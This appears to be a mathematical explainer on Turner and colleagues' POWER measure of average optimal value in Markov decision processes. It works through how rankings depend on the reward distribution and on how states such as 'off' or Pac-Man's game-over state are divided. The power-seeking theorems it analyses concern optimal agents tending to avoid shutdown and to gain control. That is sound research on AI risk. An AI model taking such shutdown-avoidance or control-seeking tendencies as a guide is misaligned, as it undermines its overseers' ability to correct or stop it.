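# How measures of average achievable value depend on the way states are divided and on the reward distribution

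## Averaging the best achievable value over random rewards

Average optimal value measures how much an agent could achieve from a given situation before anyone has specified its goal. To calculate it, one draws many goals at random, finds the best result the agent could reach for each, and averages those results. Someone with savings, good health and free time scores much higher than a prisoner, because most of the things that person might want are within reach.

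The version with the most theory behind it is POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) defined it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which studies whether agents that pursue their goals optimally would tend to gain control over their surroundings for most goals. A five-state model is enough to show the whole calculation.

### A model with five states

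The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Each state is a distinct possible situation, and the agent is in exactly one state at each time step.

The agent begins in a state called "start", where it has two actions. One switches the agent off and leads to "off", a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. The other leads to "fork", where the agent chooses between two more terminal states, "left" and "right". All actions are deterministic.

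So far the MDP is rewardless. It describes what can happen and leaves open what is worth having. A reward function fills that gap by giving every state a number, which the agent collects at each time step it spends there. In a terminal state the agent collects the same number over and over, and this holds for "off" too. (It may seem odd that a switched-off agent goes on collecting anything. It helps to read the number as how good it is, by the standard of the goal, for the world to be in that state.)

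The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each time step of delay. The present reward has weight 1, the next has weight γ, and the one after that has weight γ². The optimal value of a state s under a reward function R, written V(s; R, γ), is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that the agent can obtain starting from s.

The rewards in this example are arbitrary: 0.5 for "start", 0.6 for "off", 0.1 for "fork", 0.3 for "left" and 0.9 for "right". With γ = 0.9, a reward r that repeats forever is worth r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r, so "off" is worth 6, "left" 3 and "right" 9. At the fork, the agent collects 0.1 and then goes right, so the fork's optimal value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. From "start", switching off is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9 and going to the fork is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.88, so the optimal value of "start"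 is 7.88.

A very impatient agent would choose differently. With γ at 0.1, a repeating reward r is worth r/0.9, so "off" is worth about 0.67 and "right" exactly 1. The fork's value drops to 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, because its own poor reward now counts for more relative to later rewards. Switching off is then the better choice, with a value of about 0.57 compared with 0.52 for going to the fork.

### From optimal value to POWER

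Everything so far applies to a single reward function. Averaging over reward functions requires a reward distribution, which is the probability distribution they are drawn from. In the simplest kind, the rewards are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the reward for each state on the list is drawn separately from the same distribution. In the example, that distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so every number in the interval is equally likely.

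The average optimal value of a state is the expectation, over reward functions R from the distribution, of its optimal value:

average optimal value of s = E[V(s; R, γ)]

Turner and colleagues start from this quantity and find two faults in it. The first is that it grows without limit in every state as the discount rate approaches 1. The reward of "off" averages 1/2, so the average optimal value of "off" is (1/2)/(1 − γ), which is 5 at a discount rate of 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. This is a problem because the interesting case for this theory is agents that care about the distant future, whose discount rates are close to 1.

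The other fault is that the sum includes the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. Under i.i.d. rewards this matters little, because it adds the same average amount to every state's value. Under other distributions it can distort comparisons between states. Suppose that a "corridor" state leads only to a single terminal state, and that the distribution gives the corridor a reward of 1 and the fork a reward of 0, with the terminal rewards uniform as before. At a discount rate of 0.5, the corridor's average optimal value is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and the fork's is 0 + 2/3 (the next few paragraphs derive the 2/3). The corridor's value is higher only because it includes a reward that the agent gets whatever it does.

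POWER removes both faults:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s; R, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward. The rewards from the next step onwards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the factor (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights sum to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards under the best available behaviour, and it must lie between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER converges as the discount rate approaches 1, and they define its value at a discount rate of 1 as that limit.

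In the example, an agent in "off" collects the same reward r at every step, so its optimal value is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the present reward leaves r/(1 − γ) − r = γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so the POWER of "off" is 1/2.

At the fork, the agent goes to the terminal state with the larger reward, m. Subtracting the present reward from the optimal value leaves γm/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the same factor, (1 − γ)/γ, gives m. The POWER of the fork is therefore the expected value of the larger of two draws. The larger of two independent uniform draws is at most x exactly when both are, which has probability x², so it exceeds x with probability 1 − x². The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the area under this curve from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

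So the fork has a POWER of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for "off". The extra 1/6 is the value, before the rewards are known, of being able to choose between the two outcomes. If a coin toss decided between "left" and "right", the agent would expect the average of the two rewards instead of the larger one, and the fork's POWER would be 1/2.

For these two states, POWER is the same at every discount rate between 0 and 1, because all future rewards come from a terminal state at most one step away. For "start", POWER depends on the discount rate. It is the expected value of the larger of the reward of "off" and the mixture (1 − γ) × (reward of "fork") + γm. As the discount rate falls towards 0, the mixture approaches the fork's own reward, so the agent in effect compares its two neighbouring states and POWER tends to 2/3. As the rate rises towards 1, the mixture approaches m, so POWER tends to 3/4,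 the expected value of the largest of three draws ("off", "left" and "right").

### The largest of n draws

The 3/4 follows from a general rule. If an agent can choose with certainty among n terminal states, and rewards are i.i.d., then the POWER of its present state, in the limit of discount rate 1, is the expected maximum of n draws from the reward distribution. Rewards collected on the way carry a vanishing share of the total weight, so only the terminal state's reward matters.

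When n rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected largest reward is n/(n + 1). All n rewards are at most x with probability xⁿ, so the expected largest is the area under 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1. It is about 0.91 for ten outcomes and 0.99 for a hundred. Each additional outcome adds less than the one before, but the distribution determines how quickly the gains shrink and whether they have an upper limit.

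The rule assumes that the agent can settle only in terminal states, but an MDP may also contain loops. An agent that can only go back and forth between two rooms gets, in the limit, the average of the two rooms' rewards, so the maximum must be taken over such loops as well as the terminal states. If the agent can also stay in either room, the loop can be left out of the maximum, because the average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one.

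In the simplest cases, counting the states an agent can reach ranks states the same way as averaging over rewards. But a plain count gives the same credit for a state the agent must leave after one step as for a state where it can remain. Empowerment, which Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani described in 2014, is a more refined relative of counting. It measures how much information the agent's actions can carry about what its sensors will register n steps later. In a deterministic world with discrete states, it equals the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose n. They give a small example in which POWER has a limit but empowerment does not, because empowerment keeps changing as n grows, depending on whether n is odd or even.

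### Optimal agents and real ones

Because its definition uses the word "optimal", POWER assumes an agent that always finds the winning lottery ticket if one of its actions amounts to buying it. As Turner and colleagues remark, there is a policy (a rule that picks an action in every state) under which the reader buys the winning ticket, yet nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery.

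They illustrate this with a model in which the agent has ten to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. In the first state, half of the actions lead to a left room and half to a right room. The left room gives easy access to two terminal states. The right room gives access to three, but two of those can each be reached by only one action, so an agent that explores at random will almost never find either. An agent that knows nothing about the model and acts at random gets, on average, the value of a single draw from the reward distribution. An agent that knows everything except the two hidden actions can choose the best of three outcomes, and a fully informed agent can choose the best of all five. With uniform rewards, the average values for these three agents are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6.

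Only the 5/6 is POWER by the standard definition. For the other two figures, Turner and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. This variant can reverse a ranking. Under the standard definition, the right room has a higher value than the left, 3/4 to 2/3. For an agent unaware of the hidden actions, the right room is worth 1/2 and the left room ranks higher.

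A higher POWER also does not mean that an optimal agent will usually go to that state. In another of the paper's examples, again with uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a second action leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. Every outcome available from the second state is also available from the first, but going through the first can be a detour. POWER measures what an agent could get from a state once it is there, so predicting where agents go requires further argument.

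### Which reward distributions the definition allows

Early versions of the paper, which first appeared in December 2019, built the theory on rewards that were i.i.d. and bounded, meaning that they stay within some finite range. Assuming i.i.d. rewards simplifies the mathematics because no state is special before the draw, but it is a strong assumption. It means that you can't infer how much a goal favours one state from how much it favours another, however similar the two are.

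Turner's online essay *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* at first contained proof sketches for reward distributions that are not i.i.d. He removed them after concluding that the actual theorems look different from what he had thought. The final version of the paper drops the i.i.d. assumption and defines POWER for any bounded reward distribution, so states may have different average rewards, and one state's reward may depend on another's.

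Turner and colleagues note that POWER is sensitive to the choice of distribution. As an extreme case, suppose the distribution puts all its probability on one reward function, which assigns 1 to "off" and 0 to everything else. The POWER of "off" is then 1 and that of the fork is 0, although the fork still offers two outcomes and "off" offers only itself. Hardly anyone would choose this distribution to measure an agent's options, but it is bounded, so the definition covers it.

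Computing POWER requires the transition probabilities, the discount rate, the list of states, and the reward distribution. The transition probabilities describe how the world responds to the agent, and the discount rate describes how patient the agent is. In the example, "off" could just as well have been listed as two states, one with the lamp lit and one with it dark, and under i.i.d. rewards each would have had its own randomly drawn reward.

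## The same options under uniform, Gaussian and other rewards

The choice of uniform rewards in the five-state example was arbitrary. To see how much depends on it, we can keep the options fixed and change only the reward distribution. If an agent can move in one step to any of n terminal states, and rewards are i.i.d., its POWER is the expected maximum of n draws from the reward distribution, whatever the discount rate. Most of the results needed here come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many draws.

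### Rewards between 0 and 1

For uniform rewards, the expected maximum is n/(n + 1), as before. Suppose instead that each state has reward 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The maximum of n rewards is then 0 only if all n are 0, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected maximum is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, it is 0.01 for one option, 0.096 for ten, 0.634 for a hundred and 0.993 for five hundred.

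Uniform and all-or-nothing rewards both lie between 0 and 1, but the value added by each extra option falls much faster under uniform rewards. Under uniform rewards, the second option adds 0.167 and the tenth adds 0.009. Under all-or-nothing rewards with p = 0.01, the second adds 0.0099 and the tenth still adds 0.0091. The first nine options most likely all give 0, so the tenth adds almost as much as the first.

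### Rewards with no upper limit

A standard Gaussian reward follows the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.) If two options have independent rewards x and y, the larger reward is (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2. The first term averages 0. The difference x − y is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation √2, and the average absolute value of a mean-zero Gaussian is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so |x − y| averages 2/√π. The larger reward therefore averages half of that, which is 1/√π, or about 0.564.

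With three options, the gap between the largest and smallest rewards is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps. Each pairwise gap averages 2/√π, so the gap between the largest and smallest averages (1/2) × 3 × 2/√π = 3/√π. Because the Gaussian is symmetric about 0, the largest reward averages half that gap, 3/(2√π), or about 0.846.

For more options, one can integrate numerically. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single draw is at most x, and let n be the number of options. The maximum exceeds x with probability 1 − Φ(x)ⁿ and falls below −x with probability (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ. The expected maximum is the integral of the first probability minus the second, over x from 0 to infinity. It is 1.029 for four options, 1.539 for ten, 1.867 for twenty and 2.508 for a hundred.

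These values grow without bound, but slowly. *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) uses standard extreme value results to prove that the expected maximum grows like √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. This leading term is a poor estimate at ordinary sizes. For a hundred options it gives 3.03, about a fifth too high. The proof also gives correction terms. Subtracting (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln n)) and adding 0.577/√(2 ln n) lowers the estimate for a hundred options to 2.56 and gives about 4.9 for a million.

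Exponential rewards have a heavier upper tail, so very high values are less rare. An exponential reward with mean 1 exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The n rewards are like the lifetimes of n light bulbs that don't age and are all switched on together. The first failure comes after 1/n on average. The surviving bulbs are as good as new, so the next failure takes a further 1/(n − 1) on average, and so on until the last bulb, which takes a further 1. The expected maximum is the average time until the last bulb fails, which is the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. It is 1.833 for three options and 5.187 for a hundred. For large n it is close to ln n + 0.577, so every doubling of the options adds about 0.69.

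*Information-theoretic convergence of extreme values to the Gumbel distribution* (2020) contains a lemma that helps explain the different growth rates. If p is the probability that a fresh draw beats the best of n earlier draws, the average of −log p is the same harmonic sum for every continuous distribution. The best of n draws is therefore typically near the level that a fresh draw exceeds with probability 0.56/n, and the distribution determines only how high that level is.

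When rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution, the largest of n draws tends to be far above a typical draw. For example, a Pareto-type reward exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)ᵃ, where the index a is larger than 1. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) derives an upper bound of (a/(a − 1)) × n^(1/a) on the expected maximum of n such draws.

The expected maximum does grow this fast, because it also has a lower bound of the same order. A single draw exceeds n^(1/a) − 1 with probability exactly 1/n, so at least one of n draws exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is always more than 0.63. The expected maximum is therefore at least 0.63 × (n^(1/a) − 1). Both bounds grow like n^(1/a), so with an index of 2, having a hundred times as many options makes the expected maximum about ten times as large.

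### When the average exists

The Gaussian, exponential and Pareto cases technically fall outside the definition of POWER, since Turner and colleagues allow only bounded distributions. They explain in a footnote that bounded rewards ensure that the average optimal value is well defined.

Bounded rewards are sufficient for that but not necessary, because the discounted total has a finite average whenever each state's absolute reward does. At each time step an agent collects at most the largest absolute reward in the model, which is at most the sum of the absolute rewards of all states. Since the model has finitely many states, this sum has a finite average, and so does the discounted total. All the distributions above meet this condition, including Pareto rewards with an index between 1 and 2, whose variance is infinite.

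To stay within the original definition, one can cap Gaussian rewards at five standard deviations on either side of the mean. Draws beyond that are so rare that the cap leaves the values given above unchanged to three decimal places.

With a Pareto index of 1 or less, the mean reward is infinite. The average best reward is then infinite whether there is one terminal state or a hundred, so POWER is undefined and cannot be used to rank options. Under the Cauchy distribution, a symmetric bell shape with very heavy tails, a single option has no average, while the best of two or more has an infinite one.

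### A common scale

The value of a hundred options under Gaussian rewards (2.508) can't be compared directly with their value under uniform rewards (0.990), because the two distributions have different means and spreads. Multiplying every reward by 100 would raise the uniform figure to 99 without changing the options or what any agent would do.

Turner (2022) proves in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that if every reward r becomes mr + b, with m positive, then POWER becomes m × POWER + b. The optimal policies stay the same because the change scales and shifts the value of every policy equally. The constant b is added to POWER unchanged because the weights in POWER sum to 1.

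The level and the unit of reward are therefore arbitrary, and a fair comparison has to fix both. The usual way is to standardise the rewards by subtracting the mean from each one and dividing by the standard deviation. A uniform reward has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/√12, so its standardised expected maximum is (n/(n + 1) − 1/2) × √12 = √3 × (n − 1)/(n + 1), which approaches √3, or 1.732, as n grows. For exponential rewards, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, so the standardised expected maximum is the harmonic sum minus 1. For all-or-nothing rewards with p = 0.01, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995.

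For n independent options under any distribution with finite variance, the expected maximum is at most (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. This result goes back to two 1954 papers, one by Gumbel and one by Hartley and David. Both are cited in *A discrete analogue of Terrell's characterization of rectangular distributions* (2022). In *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information*, Papadatos (2014) credits them and Plackett's 1947 work with the matching bound on the expected gap between the largest and smallest draw.

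The bound for the maximum follows from a short calculation. Let Q(u) be the reward below which a fraction u of the distribution lies, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. A single draw is Q(u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹ instead. Since Q(u) − μ averages 0 over uniform u, one can subtract 1 from that density without changing the result:

expected maximum − μ = ∫ (Q(u) − μ)(nuⁿ⁻¹ − 1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

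By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of a product of two functions is at most the product of the square roots of the integrals of their squares. The square of Q(u) − μ integrates to σ², and the square of nuⁿ⁻¹ − 1 integrates to n²/(2n − 1) − 2 + 1, which equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Multiplying the square roots of these integrals gives the bound σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1).

Each standardised value below is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n options exceeds a single option on average.

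| Options | Uniform | Gaussian | Exponential | All-or-nothing, p = 0.01 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.564 | 0.500 | 0.099 | 0.577 |
| 3 | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.198 | 0.894 |
| 4 | 1.039 | 1.029 | 1.083 | 0.296 | 1.134 |
| 10 | 1.417 | 1.539 | 1.929 | 0.860 | 2.065 |
| 20 | 1.567 | 1.867 | 2.598 | 1.730 | 3.042 |
| 100 | 1.698 | 2.508 | 4.187 | 6.271 | 7.018 |
| Limit | 1.732 | none | none | 9.950 | none |

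Uniform rewards give a slightly higher average achievable value than Gaussian rewards for up to four options, and a lower one for five or more. With two options, no distribution gives a higher average than the uniform.

The all-or-nothing column runs from the lowest value in the table to nearly the highest possible, although the reward never exceeds 1 before standardising. The distribution with the largest possible gain from n options is also bounded, because Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when Q(u) − μ is proportional to nuⁿ⁻¹ − 1. For a hundred options, raising a uniform random number between 0 and 1 to the 99th power gives this distribution, so almost every reward is close to 0 and a few are close to 1.

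The table also gives the range of POWER in more complicated models. Turner proves that under i.i.d. rewards, every state's POWER lies between the mean reward and the expected maximum of n reward draws, where n is the number of states in the model. In a model with 100 states, the POWER of any two states can therefore differ by at most 1.7 standard deviations if rewards are uniform, and by at most 6.3 if they are all-or-nothing with p = 0.01.

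Between those extremes, POWER is sometimes a weighted average of expected maxima. In one of Turner's examples, the agent can choose between two states at the first step and among three at the second, and has no choice after that. For uniform rewards, POWER is (1 − γ)(2/3 + (3/4)γ) + (1/2)γ². For standard Gaussian rewards, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/2 become 0.564, 0.846 and 0.

### Which state ranks higher

So far, the reward distribution has changed how much an extra option is worth. A separate question is whether it also changes which of two states has the higher POWER.

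If the agent can reach every outcome with certainty and equally soon, a state with more options ranks higher whenever rewards are drawn i.i.d. from a non-degenerate distribution with a finite mean. Non-degenerate means that the draws don't all give the same number. Suppose one state offers n terminal states and another offers n + 1. The extra option never lowers the maximum reward, and raises it whenever its reward beats the other n. Because the distribution is non-degenerate, there is some level that a draw has a positive probability of exceeding and a positive probability of not exceeding. There is therefore a positive probability that the extra option is above that level while the others are all at or below it, so the expected maximum is higher with n + 1 options.

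This pattern can fail when transitions are random. Suppose that state A always lets the agent choose among three terminal states. From state B, a fair coin toss either sends the agent to one fixed terminal state or lets it choose among twenty. The POWER of A is the expected maximum of three draws. The POWER of B, in the limit of discount rate 1, is half the mean plus half the expected maximum of twenty draws. Under uniform rewards, B's POWER is (1/2 + 20/21)/2, or 0.726, compared with 3/4 for A.

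| Reward distribution | POWER of A | POWER of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.750 | 0.726 | A |
| Standard Gaussian | 0.846 | 0.934 | B |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.833 | 2.299 | B |
| All-or-nothing, p = 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.096 | B |
| All-or-nothing, p = 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.750 | A |

Standardising the rewards can't remove the reversal, because shifting and rescaling affect A and B alike. The ranking depends on the ratio of the gain from twenty options to the gain from three, both measured from the mean. B has only a half chance of the larger gain, so it ranks higher exactly when this ratio exceeds 2. The ratio is 1.81 for uniform rewards, 2.21 for Gaussian, 3.12 for exponential and 8.7 for all-or-nothing rewards with p = 0.01.

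The ranking depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution. If rewards well above the average are rare, three options will probably miss them, and twenty have a much better chance of including one. If good rewards are common, three options usually include one, and the other seventeen add little. Knowing that rewards are bounded isn't enough to determine the ranking, which differs between the two all-or-nothing rows even though the possible rewards in both are 0 and 1. The ranking switches between p = 0.29, where B leads by 0.644 to 0.642, and p = 0.30, where A leads by 0.657 to 0.650.

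Delay can have the same effect as the coin. Suppose that all transitions are deterministic, and that state C offers an immediate choice of three terminal states, while state D leads to a single intermediate state, from which the agent chooses among twenty. Turner shows that under i.i.d. rewards, the POWER of a state with only one successor is (1 − γ) × mean + γ × (POWER of the successor). At a discount rate of 1/2, this is the same equal-weight average as for B, so C and D have the same POWER as A and B, respectively, in every row of the table. As the discount rate approaches 1, the delay stops mattering and D ranks higher under all five distributions.

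A person unsure which distribution to use might mix them. Turner proves that POWER under a mixture of distributions is the average of the POWER values under each, weighted in the same proportions. Suppose a single draw decides whether the whole reward function comes from the uniform distribution or from the all-or-nothing one with p = 0.01. A leads by 0.024 under the uniform distribution and trails by 0.066 under the all-or-nothing one, so A ranks higher overall only if the uniform distribution has a weight above about 0.74. This threshold also depends on the units. If the all-or-nothing prize is 10 instead of 1, the weight has to exceed 0.97.

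Small errors in the distribution matter less. For rewards between 0 and 1, Turner proves that changing the distribution changes any state's POWER by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same event. A leads by 0.024 under uniform rewards, so at least one of the two POWER values must change by 0.012 or more to reverse the order. A therefore stays ahead if no event's probability changes by that much.

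For some pairs of states, comparing them across all permutations of the rewards gives a ranking that holds for every i.i.d. distribution. A and B have no such ranking because their order reverses between distributions.

### How often an action is optimal

Theorem F.142 in Turner's thesis shows that changing the distribution of i.i.d. rewards can change which action is most likely to be optimal. This is easy to mistake for a result about POWER, but the theorem covers only how often an action is best, while average achievable value also depends on how much better it is than the others.

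The numbers in Turner's example fit a model with two actions. "Up" leads to a terminal state with reward x. "Right" leads to a state with reward y and from there to a terminal state with reward z. Going up is optimal when x > (1 − γ)y + γz. Under uniform rewards, up is optimal half the time at every discount rate.

In Turner's other distribution, the probability that a reward is at most v is F(v) = v², which makes high rewards more common than low ones. The probability that "up" is optimal is then 1 minus the average of ((1 − γ)y + γz)². A reward averages 2/3 and its square averages 1/2, so the average is (1/2)((1 − γ)² + γ²) + 2γ(1 − γ) × 4/9, which simplifies to 1/2 − γ(1 − γ)/9. "Up" is therefore optimal with probability 1/2 + γ(1 − γ)/9, or about 0.528 at a discount rate of 1/2.

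The formula printed in the thesis is slightly different: (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20. In this model, that formula is correct for F(v) = v³, so the exponent in the caption looks like a slip. For v³, the averages of a reward, its square and its cube are 3/4, 3/5 and 1/2. The cube of the mixture then averages 1/2 − 3γ(1 − γ)/20, and subtracting that from 1 gives the printed formula. The theorem is unaffected, since both expressions exceed 1/2 for any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

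"Up" and "right" are equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards, but "right" is more likely to be optimal when high rewards are rare. For example, if each reward is the square of a uniform draw, so that F(v) = √v, and the discount rate is 1/2, then "up" is optimal with probability 1 minus the average of √((u² + w²)/2), where u and w are uniform. The average of √(u² + w²) is the average distance from a corner of a unit square to a random point inside it, about 0.765. Dividing by √2 gives 0.541, so "up" is optimal about 46 per cent of the time.

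POWER does not reflect any of this. The state reached by going up has POWER equal to the mean reward, because the agent can only stay there. The state reached by going right has the same POWER, because its only future is one terminal state. This holds under every i.i.d. reward distribution with a finite mean.

### Gridworld experiments

In 2022, researchers computed POWER in gridworlds, which are mazes of square cells that an agent moves through one cell at a time. In the single-agent experiments, they drew each cell's reward independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They tried different mazes and discount rates from 0.01 to 0.99, but reported no results for any other reward distribution.

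At a discount rate of 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions and lowest in dead ends. That ranking should hold for any non-degenerate i.i.d. distribution with a finite mean, because such a short-sighted agent in effect chooses the best cell within one step, and a junction gives it more cells to choose from. At 0.99, POWER was highest near the centre of the maze. A central cell is closer to distant rewards, which matters more when the best of them is likely to be much better than a decent reward nearby. The comparison of C and D depended on the same trade-off, so the maps for far-sighted agents could look different under rewards with a heavier upper tail. Differences in POWER between cells would vanish only in the limit as the discount rate approaches 1, where Turner proves that all states have the same POWER if each can reach every other.

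## Splitting the game-over state in Pac-Man

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze and loses a life when the character touches a ghost. Turner's online essay *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* uses the game to answer an objection he had heard from several people, that whoever writes the list of states decides the result. If one action in a model leads to a single terminal state and another leads to several, a critic can say that the single state is really a million states that look alike to us. An optimal agent would then tend to go there, because it would have a million endings to choose from. Turner once accepted this argument but now rejects it.

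His version of the game keeps Pac-Man's rules but replaces its scoring with random reward functions. After losing the last life, the player enters a terminal game-over state that shows the final configuration of the maze. In the position he considers, moving left means dying to the red ghost and moving right means staying alive. He argues that when the discount rate is near 1, most reward functions favour staying alive, because a dead player is stuck in one terminal state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which extends the theory to decision-makers that need not be optimal, repeats the example and states that for most reward functions in Pac-Man, it is optimal to stay alive for at least one time step.

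The objection then becomes a question about counting. Why should the red ghost lead to one game-over state and not, in Turner's deliberately absurd figure, to "5 googolplex" of them? (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.)

### If the player can choose the ending

In a small model of the objection, moving left leads to a state called "caught", and moving right leads to "alive". From "alive", the agent can choose among three terminal states, while from "caught" it can only reach the game-over state. The real game has far more outcomes, but three are enough to show the effect. With i.i.d. uniform rewards, the POWER of "alive" is 3/4 and the POWER of "caught" is 1/2 at every discount rate.

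Splitting the game-over state into k versions that the agent can choose among (a chosen split) raises the POWER of "caught" to k/(k + 1). With two versions, it is 0.667. With three, it is 0.75, the same as for "alive", and with four it is 0.8, so "caught" ranks above "alive". With 5 googolplex versions, it is less than one part in 5 googolplex below 1.

The crossing point is the same under every non-degenerate i.i.d. reward distribution with a finite mean, because the best of four options is worth more on average than the best of three. The margin does depend on the distribution. At k = 4, "caught" leads by 0.05 under uniform rewards, by 0.183 under standard Gaussian rewards and by 0.25 under exponential rewards with mean 1.

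Splitting the game-over state also changes optimal behaviour. As the discount rate approaches 1, an optimal agent goes to whichever of the k + 3 terminal states has the highest reward. If rewards are i.i.d. and continuous, so that ties have probability 0, each of those states is equally likely to be the best. Moving left is therefore optimal with probability k/(k + 3), which is 1/4 for one game-over state, 1/2 for three and 4/7 for four. In the same limit, the POWER of the position where the agent makes this choice is (k + 3)/(k + 4) under uniform rewards, which rises from 0.8 to 0.875 as k goes from 1 to 4.

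The split also changes which action the formal result applies to. Turner and colleagues prove that if the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after another, with the states relabelled, then the first action leads on average to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. With one game-over state, the futures after moving right include a copy of those after moving left, which kills Pac-Man. With four versions of that state, the futures after moving left include a copy of those after moving right, so the theorem applies to dying instead.

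All of this assumes that the agent can reach the new versions only by dying now. But a player who survives can usually die later. Suppose that one of the three outcomes open to "alive" is to die to the same ghost after all, with the same k versions to choose from. In the limit of discount rate 1, "alive" then offers k + 2 outcomes and "caught" offers k. The lead of "alive" is

(k + 2)/(k + 3) − k/(k + 1) = 2/((k + 1)(k + 3)),

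which is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.057 for k = 4. It shrinks as k grows but never becomes negative. An optimal agent may still head straight for the ghost, since staying alive first can be a detour.

Splitting "game over" by the details on Turner's game-over screen can even favour survival. A player who dies later, with more dots eaten, ends in a different terminal state because the final configuration is different. If survival can lead to ten such deaths in addition to the original three outcomes, "alive" has 13 outcomes and a POWER of 13/14, or 0.929, while "caught" stays at 1/2. Dividing "game over" more finely therefore raises the value of dying now only to the extent that dying now lets the player choose among the new versions.

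### If chance picks the ending

Suppose the game instead picks one of the k versions at random, each with probability 1/k (a chance split). The POWER of "caught" stays at 1/2, because the agent expects the average of k rewards, each with mean 1/2. The split has its effect one step earlier, where the agent can choose or avoid the game-over option.

The simplest case has a single alternative, whose reward is also uniform between 0 and 1. Let a be the average of the k game-over rewards under a given reward function. The alternative is worse than a with probability a, and the agent then settles for a. With probability 1 − a the alternative is better, and its reward then averages (1 + a)/2. The better of the two is therefore worth, on average,

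a × a + (1 − a)(1 + a)/2 = (1 + a²)/2.

It remains to average a² over reward functions. The average of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The mean of a is 1/2. A uniform reward has variance 1/12, and averaging k independent rewards divides the variance by k, so a² averages 1/4 + 1/(12k). The expected value of the better option is then

(1 + 1/4 + 1/(12k))/2 = 5/8 + 1/(24k).

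That is 0.667 with one game-over state, 0.646 with two versions and 0.635 with four, and it falls towards 0.625 as k grows.

The value falls because an agent that can turn an option down benefits from uncertainty about its reward. It takes the option when the reward is high and avoids it when the reward is low. Averaging over many versions removes most of the highs and lows, so the game-over option ends up worth close to 1/2 under almost every reward function. The same reasoning applies to any i.i.d. distribution with a finite mean, so splitting the state into equally likely versions can never raise the value of having the option.

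In the Pac-Man model, the alternative to dying is the best of three survival outcomes. For a given a, this outcome is below a with probability a³. Integrating as before gives an average of (3 + a⁴)/4 for the better of survival and death. With one game-over state, a⁴ averages 1/5, so the overall average is 0.8. With very many versions of the game-over state, a is close to 1/2, so the overall average is close to 0.766.

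Moving left also becomes optimal less often, because its probability of being optimal, a³, averages 1/4 with one game-over state and approaches 1/8 with many. This effect depends on the reward distribution. Under exponential rewards, the mean lies at the 63rd percentile, so the limit is 0.632³, or about 0.253, and the split barely changes how often moving left is optimal.

If the versions have unequal probabilities, the variance of the average is the variance of a single reward times the sum of the squared probabilities. The formula for a single alternative becomes 5/8 plus that sum divided by 24. Splitting off a rare variant of an ending therefore barely lowers the value. With two versions at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it falls from 0.6667 to 0.6658.

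Real situations often combine choice and chance. Suppose "game over" is split into 400 versions in four groups of 100, and the player chooses the group but chance picks the version within it. Under standard Gaussian rewards, the average of each group is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/10. The best of the four groups is therefore worth 1.029/10, or about 0.103, while the best of the three survival outcomes is worth 0.846. If the player could choose freely among all 400 versions, dying would be worth almost 3. Which state offers more therefore depends on how much the player controls, even when the number of ways to end the game is fixed at 400.

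### Splitting every state the same way

One might hope to avoid the problem by treating all states alike. If a critic may split the game-over state, a defender may split the survival outcomes just as finely. Suppose, then, that every terminal state becomes m versions and that the agent can choose among them. "Alive" now offers 3m outcomes and "caught" offers m. (Splitting "alive" and "caught" themselves has no effect on their own POWER, which leaves out the present reward.)

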